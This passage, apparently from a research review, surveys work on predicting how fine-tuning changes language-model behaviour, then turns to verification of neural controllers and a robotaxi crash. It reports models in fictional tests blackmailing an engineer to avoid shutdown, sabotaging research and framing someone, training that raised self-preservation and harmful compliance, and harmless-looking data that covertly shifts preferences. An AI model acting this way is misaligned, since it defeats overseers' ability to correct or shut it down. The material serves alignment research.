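The effect is hard to predict from the data alone. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to snapshots of a model from different points in its original training. Some snapshots became more misaligned, and others became slightly safer. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.8% to 45.4% with the insecure code and to 47.9% with the secure code. Ranking the two datasets by how harmful they looked would have given the wrong order.

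### Measuring spillover between traits

Hunter and colleagues replaced such isolated surprises with a systematic survey. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, sycophancy, power-seeking, risk affinity and a tendency to claim sentience. For each trait they wrote 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, and another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100. They then tried to strengthen each trait in four ways:

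- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- GRPO, a policy gradient method, with the trait's score as the reward

The system prompt and the examples change the state but not the policy, because they don't change the model's weights. The researchers used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Some methods could not be used on all three.

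*Spillover* from trait A to trait B is the change in B when someone tries to strengthen A. To compute it, Hunter and colleagues convert each score s to

ln [(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)]

and average the result over the test questions for B. They subtract the model's average before the intervention and divide by the standard deviation for that trait. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90. Across all methods, the average spillover was about a quarter as large as the change in the trait the researchers were aiming at.

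Forecasts are scored by *rank correlation*, which compares the order of trait pairs sorted by predicted spillover with their order sorted by observed spillover. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. A forecast that predicts twice the observed size of every effect still scores 1, so a high rank correlation does not mean that the predicted sizes are right.

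### What predicted the spillover

The table shows how well different sources of information predicted spillover from supervised fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average drift when the same model is fine-tuned on other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
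| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between personality traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | about 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in ranks that a straight line accounts for. This share is half for the best predictor and about an eighth for Claude.

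The best predictor has an advantage that may not carry over to other datasets. All three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait, so any quirk in those answers affects all three. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of the data from those of the model, because an answer written to show one trait usually hints at others. The result is good evidence that testing a dataset on one model can show how it will affect another, but weaker evidence that training for "cooperation" has a typical side effect regardless of who writes the examples.

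Average drift ignores which trait the new training targets. It predicts that training on cooperation will change narcissism by the average amount that training on the other traits did. This works as well as a system prompt, so much of the spillover would have happened whichever trait was trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run made the model show less concern for the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim sentience more often. These changes closely resembled the differences between the model and its own base version, with a correlation of 0.88. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the character that earlier training gave the assistant.

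A forecaster should therefore not assume that a model will behave as before in situations the new training data doesn't cover. Even the neutral datasets, which the researchers designed to teach no particular trait, moved Qwen3.5-9B slightly in the same directions.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, could read the test questions and scoring rules but not the results. It made one set of forecasts for all three models. The three models also predicted their own changes by answering whether training on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another. They did worse than Claude, so any privileged knowledge they had about their own weights evidently helped little here.

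### Same trait, different training

When supervised fine-tuning and GRPO strengthened the same trait, their side effects differed, with a correlation of only 0.42. GRPO's side effects on other models were a better predictor of its side effects on a given model, with a correlation of 0.63. GRPO's side effects were also fairly symmetric. If strengthening trait A raised trait B, strengthening B tended to raise A, and predictions based on this rule alone reached a correlation of 0.56. The same rule was almost useless for supervised fine-tuning.

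Hunter and colleagues take the difference as evidence against a strong version of the *persona selection model*, which holds that training mainly selects one of the characters a model learned from its original training text. If training did only that, the method used to elicit a trait should matter little. Part of the difference may also come from who wrote the training answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, whereas under GRPO each model learned from its own answers. In a side experiment on an earlier version of their dataset, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on ordinary answers by three other models. Its traits shifted strongly toward those of one of the three, clearly toward those of another, and no more than chance would explain toward those of the third.

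Several harmless-looking traits raised harmful ones in all three models. The numbers are average spillovers from supervised fine-tuning, in standard deviations:

| Training to strengthen | Also raised | By |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
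| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

Human psychology would have been a poor basis for predicting the effects of cooperation training. When told to assume that models respond to such training as people do, Claude predicted that they would become more agreeable and less willing to help with harm, but the training had the opposite effect on both traits.

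These are the largest of many effects, and no training run was repeated. Selecting the largest noisy measurements tends to exaggerate effects, but agreement among three models makes it unlikely that these are pure noise. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even when its purpose is benign.

### One line for several models

Forecasts are more accurate when they concern how far a single trait spreads from one topic to another. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers. For the unsafe trait, they trained the models on medical advice or extreme sports, then measured how often they gave unsafe answers on topics such as cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself repairs.

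Let p be the rate of such answers on the training topic and q the rate on another topic. They found that, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. For a given pair of topics, the same α and β fitted all five models fairly well. Changes to the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights moved a model along the line but hardly changed the line itself. A developer who uses these settings to reduce unsafe answers about home repairs will mostly succeed by teaching the model less about the medical task too.

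Training different layers did change the line. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope β for home repairs was 0.63; when they trained only the last three, it was 0.37. The table shows what these slopes would imply if α were −0.5 in both cases, a value chosen here for illustration.

| Unsafe answers on medical questions | On home repairs, first layers trained | On home repairs, last layers trained |
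|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |

A lower slope reduces the spread only once the model has learned the trained behavior well. Training the last layers gave a lower slope for unsafe answers in 48 of 50 comparisons. Sycophantic models, however, were about equally sycophantic on every topic, whichever layers the researchers trained.

To test the line's forecasts, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers, but some models deviated a lot. After training on extreme sports, one model's slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others, so the line would have substantially overestimated how quickly that model's unsafe medical advice increased.

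Using the line requires measuring the new model's behavior on the training topic and other models' behavior on the topic of interest. For example, researchers can avoid testing a new model on home repairs only if someone has already tested similar models on that topic.

### Does one test predict another?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one unfamiliar test also does well on others. They fine-tuned models from two openly available families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using at most 128 examples. They then tested the models on seven other datasets for the same task.

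Good models tend to do well on every test, which would produce a correlation even if the tests had nothing else in common. Boglioni and colleagues therefore predicted each unfamiliar test score from the score on the familiar test and kept only the difference between prediction and result. During training, these differences rose and fell together for some pairs of unfamiliar tests and moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could behave differently in different models. Larger models were no more consistent. One model with 30 billion parameters averaged 86% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

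This is compatible with the line that Mukherjee and colleagues found, which predicts results on an unfamiliar topic from results on the familiar one. Boglioni and colleagues studied the errors in such predictions. In their experiments, a model that did better than predicted on one test did not reliably do so on the next. They covered only one kind of task and measured accuracy, so the errors may be more consistent for traits such as sycophancy.

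### Reading the training data

Mukherjee and colleagues' method still requires training the model before forecasting its behavior elsewhere. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask for a forecast before training. Each of their more than 5,000 questions names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure significantly more common, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would.

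To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets. Ten datasets each demonstrate one failure in one subject area, and six are harmless. The other sixteen come from real training collections, and most of those have flawed examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%. The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned option. In one question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option is to praise the idea.

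The test was demanding because forecasters could learn from the 12 weaker models but had to answer questions about the five strongest, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were trained on held-out datasets.

The main score is *AUROC*, the chance that a random case where the failure appeared received a higher forecast than a random case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

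| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.45 |
| 17 leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four extra signals | 0.79 |
| A simple statistical model using the same four signals | 0.80 |

The four signals are all available before training:

- how often this type of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
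- how coherently the dataset encourages this failure, as judged by an AI system that searches the data and writes a report
- the highest such rating across all types of failure
- how often the model already chooses the misaligned option

A logistic regression fitted to the outcomes of the earlier runs estimates the probability of a given failure from the model's existing behavior and two ratings of the data. The first rates how strongly the data encourages that failure, and the second is the highest such rating for any failure. Of the two ratings, the regression relies almost entirely on the second. This fits emergent misalignment, where the harm spreads beyond the subject of the examples. The model's existing behavior contributed little to the prediction.

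The results are less encouraging when measured by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would score about 0.17. The statistical model scored 0.134, while GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same signals, scored 0.206. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the statistical model, but its probabilities were less accurate than the constant 22% forecast.

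Some forecasters also received the outcomes for weaker models fine-tuned on the same data. They did worse than the statistical model, which is surprising because the same kind of information was the best predictor in Hunter and colleagues' study. This may be because the forecasters either had a language model interpret a table of outcomes or took a simple majority vote, while Hunter and colleagues compared effect sizes directly. The gap between the weaker and stronger models may also have mattered.

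### What the forecasts do not cover

Chen, Lee and colleagues use multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for open-ended behavior, but in one of their experiments, an improvement on those questions did not clearly carry over to open-ended conversations. They used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 real training conversations, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. Filtering reduced the resulting misalignment on the multiple-choice questions in all four models. They also tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor talks to a model over many turns. Fine-tuning raised the Petri misalignment score by 0.09 with the filtered data and by 0.13 with the unfiltered data, a difference within the margin of error.

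The forecasts also cover only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of about 1,000 examples. Since GRPO and supervised fine-tuning had different side effects in Hunter and colleagues' experiments, a forecaster fitted to one may do poorly on the other. Forecasting a failure also requires someone to name it in advance. Chen, Lee and colleagues propose predicting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, but have not tested this on types of failure missing from the earlier runs.

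### Simulating the training

An AI system that reads the data can detect only what is visible in the text. Wang and colleagues studied data that look harmless but change a model's preferences. In one dataset, people and language models had removed everything apparently related to pandas, yet a model fine-tuned on it named the panda as its favorite animal more often. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found the bias.

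Their method imitates the effect of training without performing it. They run the original model on the training examples and record its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes, at the last word of every example. Averaging these gives one vector h per layer. They then ask the model about its favorite animal while adding a multiple of h to the activations a in each layer:

a′ = a + αh

If the model now names pandas more often, the method predicts that training would have the same effect. The prediction took about 450 seconds of computing time on one processor for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for the training itself. The results for this model were mixed:

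| Favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction correctly in three cases and the approximate size in two. It was badly wrong about New York City, predicting that the data would make the model favor the city when training nearly eliminated that preference. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between data, model and behavior subtle and leave the anomaly to later work.

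Even the successes are not quite forecasts, because the researchers tried values of α between 0 and 8, reported the best result, and gave no rule for choosing α in advance. The choice has a large effect. In a separate test with the Reagan data, raising α from 2 to 3 lowered the predicted rate from around 20% to between 0% and 12%, because pushing the activations too far makes the model produce nonsense. The method also needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

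### Alignment training that carried over

Companies that train models face the reverse problem of getting good behavior to spread from the training examples to situations they did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct misbehavior in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

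The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test scenarios, using example answers in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehavior on the test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

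They got the same improvement from a dataset that looks much less like the test. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, without using tools or acting on its own. This took 3 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), compared with 85 million for the best dataset of scenarios like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behavior. Training on test-like scenarios had not improved the results of such audits.

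In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. Both versions of the dataset fit the description "advice on ethical dilemmas", so a forecaster would need to read the answers themselves.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to the reinforcement learning conversations also helped somewhat, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

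Training does not always carry over best to the states it most resembles. The advice dataset resembled the test less and worked better per token. Kutasov and colleagues believe this is because the dataset teaches the reasons for good behavior instead of only the behavior. They proposed this explanation after seeing results they call surprising, then used it successfully to choose their next experiments. They acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings.

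Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less favorable assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gave the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment as one reason for the interpretability team's choice of work.

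Kutasov and colleagues report controlled experiments, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller models, and highlight the methods that worked, while Lindsey gives an overall judgment about alignment training, including training that did not work. The two accounts agree more than it may seem, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training fixed the test results without fixing much else. Together, they suggest that good behavior can spread widely, but that developers cannot count on this and so far mostly find out by training a model and testing it.

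AI systems can now do much of that trial and error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods against ten types of failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. Because the methods transferred to larger models, a forecaster can use a result on a small model as evidence of what the same training will do to a bigger one.

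### Theory or measurements

In all these studies, the most accurate forecasts rely on measurements of similar models or similar training runs, and very little on theories of the optimizer. For example, the idea that reinforcement learning selects a policy close to the original one helps explain why it disturbs other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, but this idea does not imply that cooperation training will make a model more punitive.

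Hunter and colleagues tested some theories more directly by telling Claude, in eight of ten versions of their experiment, to base its forecasts on a particular account of generalization. These accounts included that training finds the simplest feature that fits the examples, that traits correspond to directions in the model's activations, and that training shifts the assistant toward characters learned from text. The rank correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and the two versions without any theory were among the best. The experiment tested the theories only as Claude applied them. A theory that produced numerical predictions might do better, as latent policy gradients did for agents in mazes, but that method also required fitting its numbers to the behavior of many related agents.

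A model's written reasoning can contain information about its future behavior that an intelligent reader misses. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained small models to read one chain of reasoning from a trained model and predict how likely it was to give the same answer again, or how its answer would change if part of the question were missing. These forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. They worked well only when the researchers built them from a copy of the model they were predicting. But they predicted answers to small variations on a question the model had just answered, which is much easier than predicting its behavior in an unfamiliar kind of situation.

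Forecasts that rely on measurements are limited when the model or the situation is new. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out a model, their line was less accurate for unsafe answers than for sycophancy. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested only models weaker than the leading ones of the time, and developers of a leading model have no stronger model on which to try its training data first. No one can calibrate a forecast for a situation in which no similar model has been observed.

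## Analyzing the finished network

After training, a forecaster with access to the network can query it directly instead of relying on similar models. But querying states one at a time can never cover a continuous range, so researchers have developed methods that analyze whole regions at once.

### Bounding every reachable state

*Reachability analysis* starts from a region of initial states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could reach. If this set never overlaps the unsafe states, no trajectory from the region is unsafe.

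The controller with an outer slope of 0.95 was trained on the earlier system, x′ = 2x + u, but training shaped it only between −1 and 1. For x above 1, substituting the controller's action gives x′ = 1.05x − 0.25, so one step maps the interval from 1 to 4 onto the interval from 0.8 to 3.95. This calculation uses only the controller and the system's equation, so it is valid even though training never visited these states.

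A large network has too many linear pieces for exact substitution, so most tools compute a set that is larger than the true one. A crude tool might bound 2x and u separately. Here 2x lies between 2 and 8 and u between −4.05 and −1.2, so x′ lies between −2.05 and 6.8. This bound is correct but far too wide, because it combines the largest x with the weakest correction. It includes states above 5, from which this controller loses control, so the tool could not prove that the system is safe. If the tool splits the range of x into four equal parts and bounds each separately, the result is 0.09 to 4.66, entirely below 5.

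In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine such splitting with linear upper and lower bounds that track how the action depends on the state. Their tool can also analyze the cases where a unit is on or off separately. They stress that a failed proof does not imply that the system is unsafe.

The tests covered 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. The safety requirement holds in eight of these problems, and the tool proved it in six. None of the six tools in the comparison could handle the other two, a quadrotor with 12 variables and a spacecraft docking task with only four, so the number of variables is evidently not the only obstacle. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) explains that exact sets become more complex with every ReLU that could be either on or off. The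 number of such ReLUs depends on the sizes of the starting region and the network, and on the number of steps.

Much larger systems can be analyzed when the starting region is small. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) bounded the motion of six linked quadrotors, which have 72 state variables in total. The starting positions and velocities varied by only 0.05. The calculation covered two seconds of flight and took about 0.2 seconds. Along the position axes, the bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories. Longer periods are harder to bound. In a test with a neural controller and a single quadrotor, 42% of the trajectories had infinite bounds, and splitting reduced this to 24%.

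### Sets that the state never leaves

For some regions, a proof can cover unlimited time. In the example, one step takes every state between −4 and 4 to a state between −3.95 and 3.95. The state is still in the original interval, so the same argument applies to every later step. Such a region is called a *forward-invariant set*.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, search for these invariant sets in a finished controller that cannot be adjusted, as a regulator would have to do with one supplied by a manufacturer. Verification software works best on box-shaped regions, but the invariant sets of a complicated system rarely have that shape. Song and colleagues therefore train a second, invertible network to map the states into new coordinates in which a box might be invariant, then use the software to try to prove that it is. The method found a proven set for all 45 test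 systems, while a baseline they adapted from earlier work found none. Each proof covers only trajectories that start inside the set it verifies.

### Lyapunov certificates

A forward-invariant set keeps the state away from danger but does not ensure that it reaches the target. A *Lyapunov function* V can prove both. It resembles an energy that the system keeps losing. If the target is zero, V has to satisfy three conditions:

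- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(x′) < V(x) for every x other than zero

If the last condition holds at every state where V is at most c, a trajectory that starts in this region stays there, because leaving would require V to rise, and the trajectory converges to the target. The set of all states from which the system converges to the target is called the *region of attraction*.

For the controller with slope 0.95, V(x) = x² is enough:

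| x | x′ | V(x) | V(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 16 | 15.60 |
| 4.9 | 4.895 | 24.01 | 23.96 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 6.05 | 36 | 36.60 |

The table samples only a few states, but algebra covers the rest. Between 0 and 1, x′ is 0.8x, so V falls by 36%. Above 1, V falls as long as 1.05x − 0.25 is less than x, which is true when x is below 5. By symmetry, the controller brings back every state between −5 and 5, which matches the threshold calculated earlier.

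In higher dimensions, a simple formula for V rarely works, so researchers often use a neural network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train V and the controller together, repeatedly searching for states that violate the conditions and correcting the networks there. They then try to prove that no violations remain, apart from a small set around the target. How much they could prove depended strongly on the size of the system:

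| System | State variables | What they proved | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking and others | 2 | Every trajectory from the region reaches a small set around the target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | The state never leaves one particular set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in space | 12 | No formal proof | – |

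More than a million trajectories sampled from the last system all converged, but targeted searches could often find states where V did not fall. A controller can therefore work well without a valid certificate, and a million successful samples do not prove that it will converge from every state.

These limits apply to systems in continuous time, where the conditions are harder to check. More generally, *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) puts the limit for verified neural Lyapunov functions at six to twelve state variables. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), some verification runs for a robot arm with eight variables took more than 12 hours.

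A certificate can come from an unreliable source as long as the method that checks it is reliable. *LLM2Cert* (2026) therefore uses language models to write candidate certificates and a solver or the proof-checking language Lean to verify them.

### Policies that already exist

Training the controller together with its certificate changes the policy, so it helps a designer but not someone who has to predict what an existing policy will do. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) starts from finished policies. Reinforcement learning often also produces a critic, which estimates future cost. This estimate is a natural candidate for the Lyapunov function V because the remaining cost usually falls as the system approaches its target.

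Discounting can make stability harder to prove. Long and colleagues illustrate this with the same system x′ = 2x + u and a cost of x² + u² per step. The best controller for a given discount factor stabilizes the system whenever that factor is above 1/3, but an earlier method, which adds a correction to the critic's estimate, can prove stability only for factors above 0.81. Long and colleagues allow V to rise temporarily, as long as a suitably weighted average of V over the next few steps is below its current value. Looking two steps ahead lowers the limit from 0.81 to 0.62, and looking further brings it closer to 1/3.

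They then applied the idea to policies that swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. These policies have to swing back and forth to gain momentum, so a V that falls at every step is hard to find. The relaxed condition held in all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart, which is strong evidence but not a proof. Their formal proofs cover only controllers trained together with the certificate, for systems with up to six variables.

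### The proof is only as good as the model

All these proofs assume that we know how the system responds to an action. Suppose the real system in the example is x′ = 2.1x + u instead of x′ = 2x + u, a 5% error in the model. In the familiar states between −1 and 1, the controller still works, but it shrinks the state by 10% per step instead of 20%. Outside that range, x′ becomes 1.15x − 0.25, and the limit of the region of attraction drops from 5 to 1.67, so the certificate no longer holds for most of the region it covered.

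Some of the largest proofs also replace the true equations with an approximation. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor's dynamics, so a successful proof applies only to the imitated dynamics. Shen and Chou acknowledge the same limitation in their guarantees for learned dynamics, and suggest adding a measured margin for the model's errors. But the learned model also has to extrapolate to unvisited states, and its errors may be largest there.

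*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability among the open challenges, along with building correct, useful models of the environment. The second challenge is especially serious for language-model agents, because nobody has equations for how people, markets or a company's software will respond to an agent's actions.

### Guarantees about averages

Statistical bounds replace the equations with a sample of trajectories. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, prove a bound of the *PAC-Bayes* type, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It applies to a probability distribution ρ over policies rather than to a single policy. A second distribution, μ, is a reference that the researchers choose largely without using the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled trajectories,

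true return ≥ sample return − √[ R²(1 − γ²ᴴ) / (T(1 − γ²)) · τ · (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ)) ]

Both returns are averages over policies drawn from ρ. R is the largest possible reward per step, T the number of trajectories, H their length and γ the discount factor. The *mixing time* τ is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer affects where the system is likely to be. The KL term grows as the data move the policies further from the reference.

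For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100. With 1,000 long trajectories, a mixing time of 10, a KL divergence of 50 and 95% confidence, the square root is about 5.2. If the policies earned 60 on average in the sample, their true average is at least 54.8. Four times as many trajectories would halve the 5.2 margin.

Earlier bounds of this kind were useless for typical problems because the data they required grew with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). The data required by Zitouni and colleagues' bound grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. They built the bound into SAC by periodically computing the guaranteed return during training and trying to raise it. On four simulated robots, the resulting agents performed about as well as ordinary SAC, and the guarantees tightened during training. For one robot, HalfCheetah, the guarantee became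 informative within 100,000 steps.

The mixing time is a weak point. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly rewards and other signals stop being correlated over time. They deliberately err on the high side, because an estimate that is too low makes the bound tighter than is justified, while one that is too high only loosens it.

The bound holds for new trajectories from the same environment and the same distribution of starting states. For the robot in the corridor, it would cover another episode starting in cell 1 but not one starting on the ledge, because the ledge has zero probability under that distribution. If deployment changes how often different states occur, the bound no longer applies.

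Even without such a change, an average can hide a rare disaster. If a dangerous state occurs in one episode out of 1,000, and the policy's return there is zero instead of 100, the average falls by only 0.1, far less than the margin of 5.2. A policy can therefore have a good certificate and still behave as badly as possible in the dangerous state.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

In *out-of-distribution detection*, a monitor tries to recognize when the policy is in a state unlike those it was trained on, without predicting what the policy will do there. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* why this matters to safety engineers. Designers specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they claim the system is safe, and outside it those claims no longer hold.

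*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes some reinforcement learning detectors that measure the agent's uncertainty about its action, and others that predict the next state and raise an alarm if the actual state is too different. The second kind can detect a change in gravity, for example, but only after its effects have appeared.

Aljaafari and colleagues' detector uses just two statistics for each state variable: its mean over a recent window and the similarity of the latest reading to the earlier ones in that window. The detector scores each variable with an algorithm that has learned which values are normal, then averages the scores. In tests with altered dynamics or disturbed sensors, it was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong earlier detectors and used about one six-hundredth of the computation.

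But scoring each variable separately could miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar values. In Key2Door, the agent often visited cell 6 and was often without the key, but it was almost never in cell 6 without the key.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement among critics to decide when to deploy a policy. The researchers train several critics to be accurate on data from the normal simulation and to disagree on data from altered versions of it. If the critics disagree strongly on a small data set from the real environment, the researchers widen the range of simulations and continue training. They deploy the policy once the disagreement falls below a threshold.

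Researchers have not agreed on what counts as unfamiliar. Danesh and colleagues call an environment familiar if its physical parameters lie where the simulations cover the intended range closely enough. They measure closeness by KL divergence and set the tolerance themselves. In benchmarks, an episode usually counts as unfamiliar because someone has changed gravity or added noise, even if the change doesn't affect the policy's performance. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the limits of a system's operational design domain from the limits of what its network has learned. For a European car that reads traffic signs, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned that sign from the few examples in its training data.

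The choice of threshold matters even more when unfamiliar states are rare. Suppose one state in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar states but also raises an alarm in 5% of familiar ones. It would produce more than 500 false alarms for each correct one.

After an alarm, a car might return control to the driver or park itself. That can prevent an accident if the driver or the parking system can handle the situation, but it doesn't show what the policy would have done. In the one-dimensional example, x = 4 is equally far outside the training range for the controllers with slopes 0.95 and 0.90. A detector that measures this distance would give the same alarm for both, although only the controller with slope 0.95 brings the state back.

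### What each method requires

| Method | What someone must know in advance | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis, Lyapunov certificates | The network and the system's dynamics | A guarantee for every trajectory from a region |
| PAC-Bayes bound | That new trajectories will come from the same distribution as the sample, and an upper limit on the mixing time | A lower limit on the average return |
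| Out-of-distribution detection | A measure of familiarity and a threshold | An alarm |

Only reachability analysis and Lyapunov certificates predict what will happen from a particular state that training never visited, but they require more knowledge than the other methods. Where that knowledge exists, a certificate can also improve the alarm. In the example with slope 0.95, a monitor based on the edge of the training data would raise an alarm whenever x is above 1 or below −1, including in many states that the controller handles well. A monitor that checks whether V(x) has reached 25 would raise an alarm only in states from which the controller fails.

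## Evidence from deployed systems in high-stakes situations

Certificates like those for pendulums and quadrotors cannot be obtained for driverless cars and language-model agents, which work among people. The available evidence consists of records of what these systems did in rare situations, and of forecasts that developers could later compare with actual use.

### A pedestrian under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

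Koopman identifies one machine-learned part of the driving system, which predicts where pedestrians will go. While the woman was crossing the taxi's lane, this part predicted that she would clear it in time, and the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. She left the lane in time but stopped in the next one, where the other car hit her. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and that car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. When she entered the taxi's lane again, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would still have avoided contact, but the taxi did not send its braking command until half a second later.

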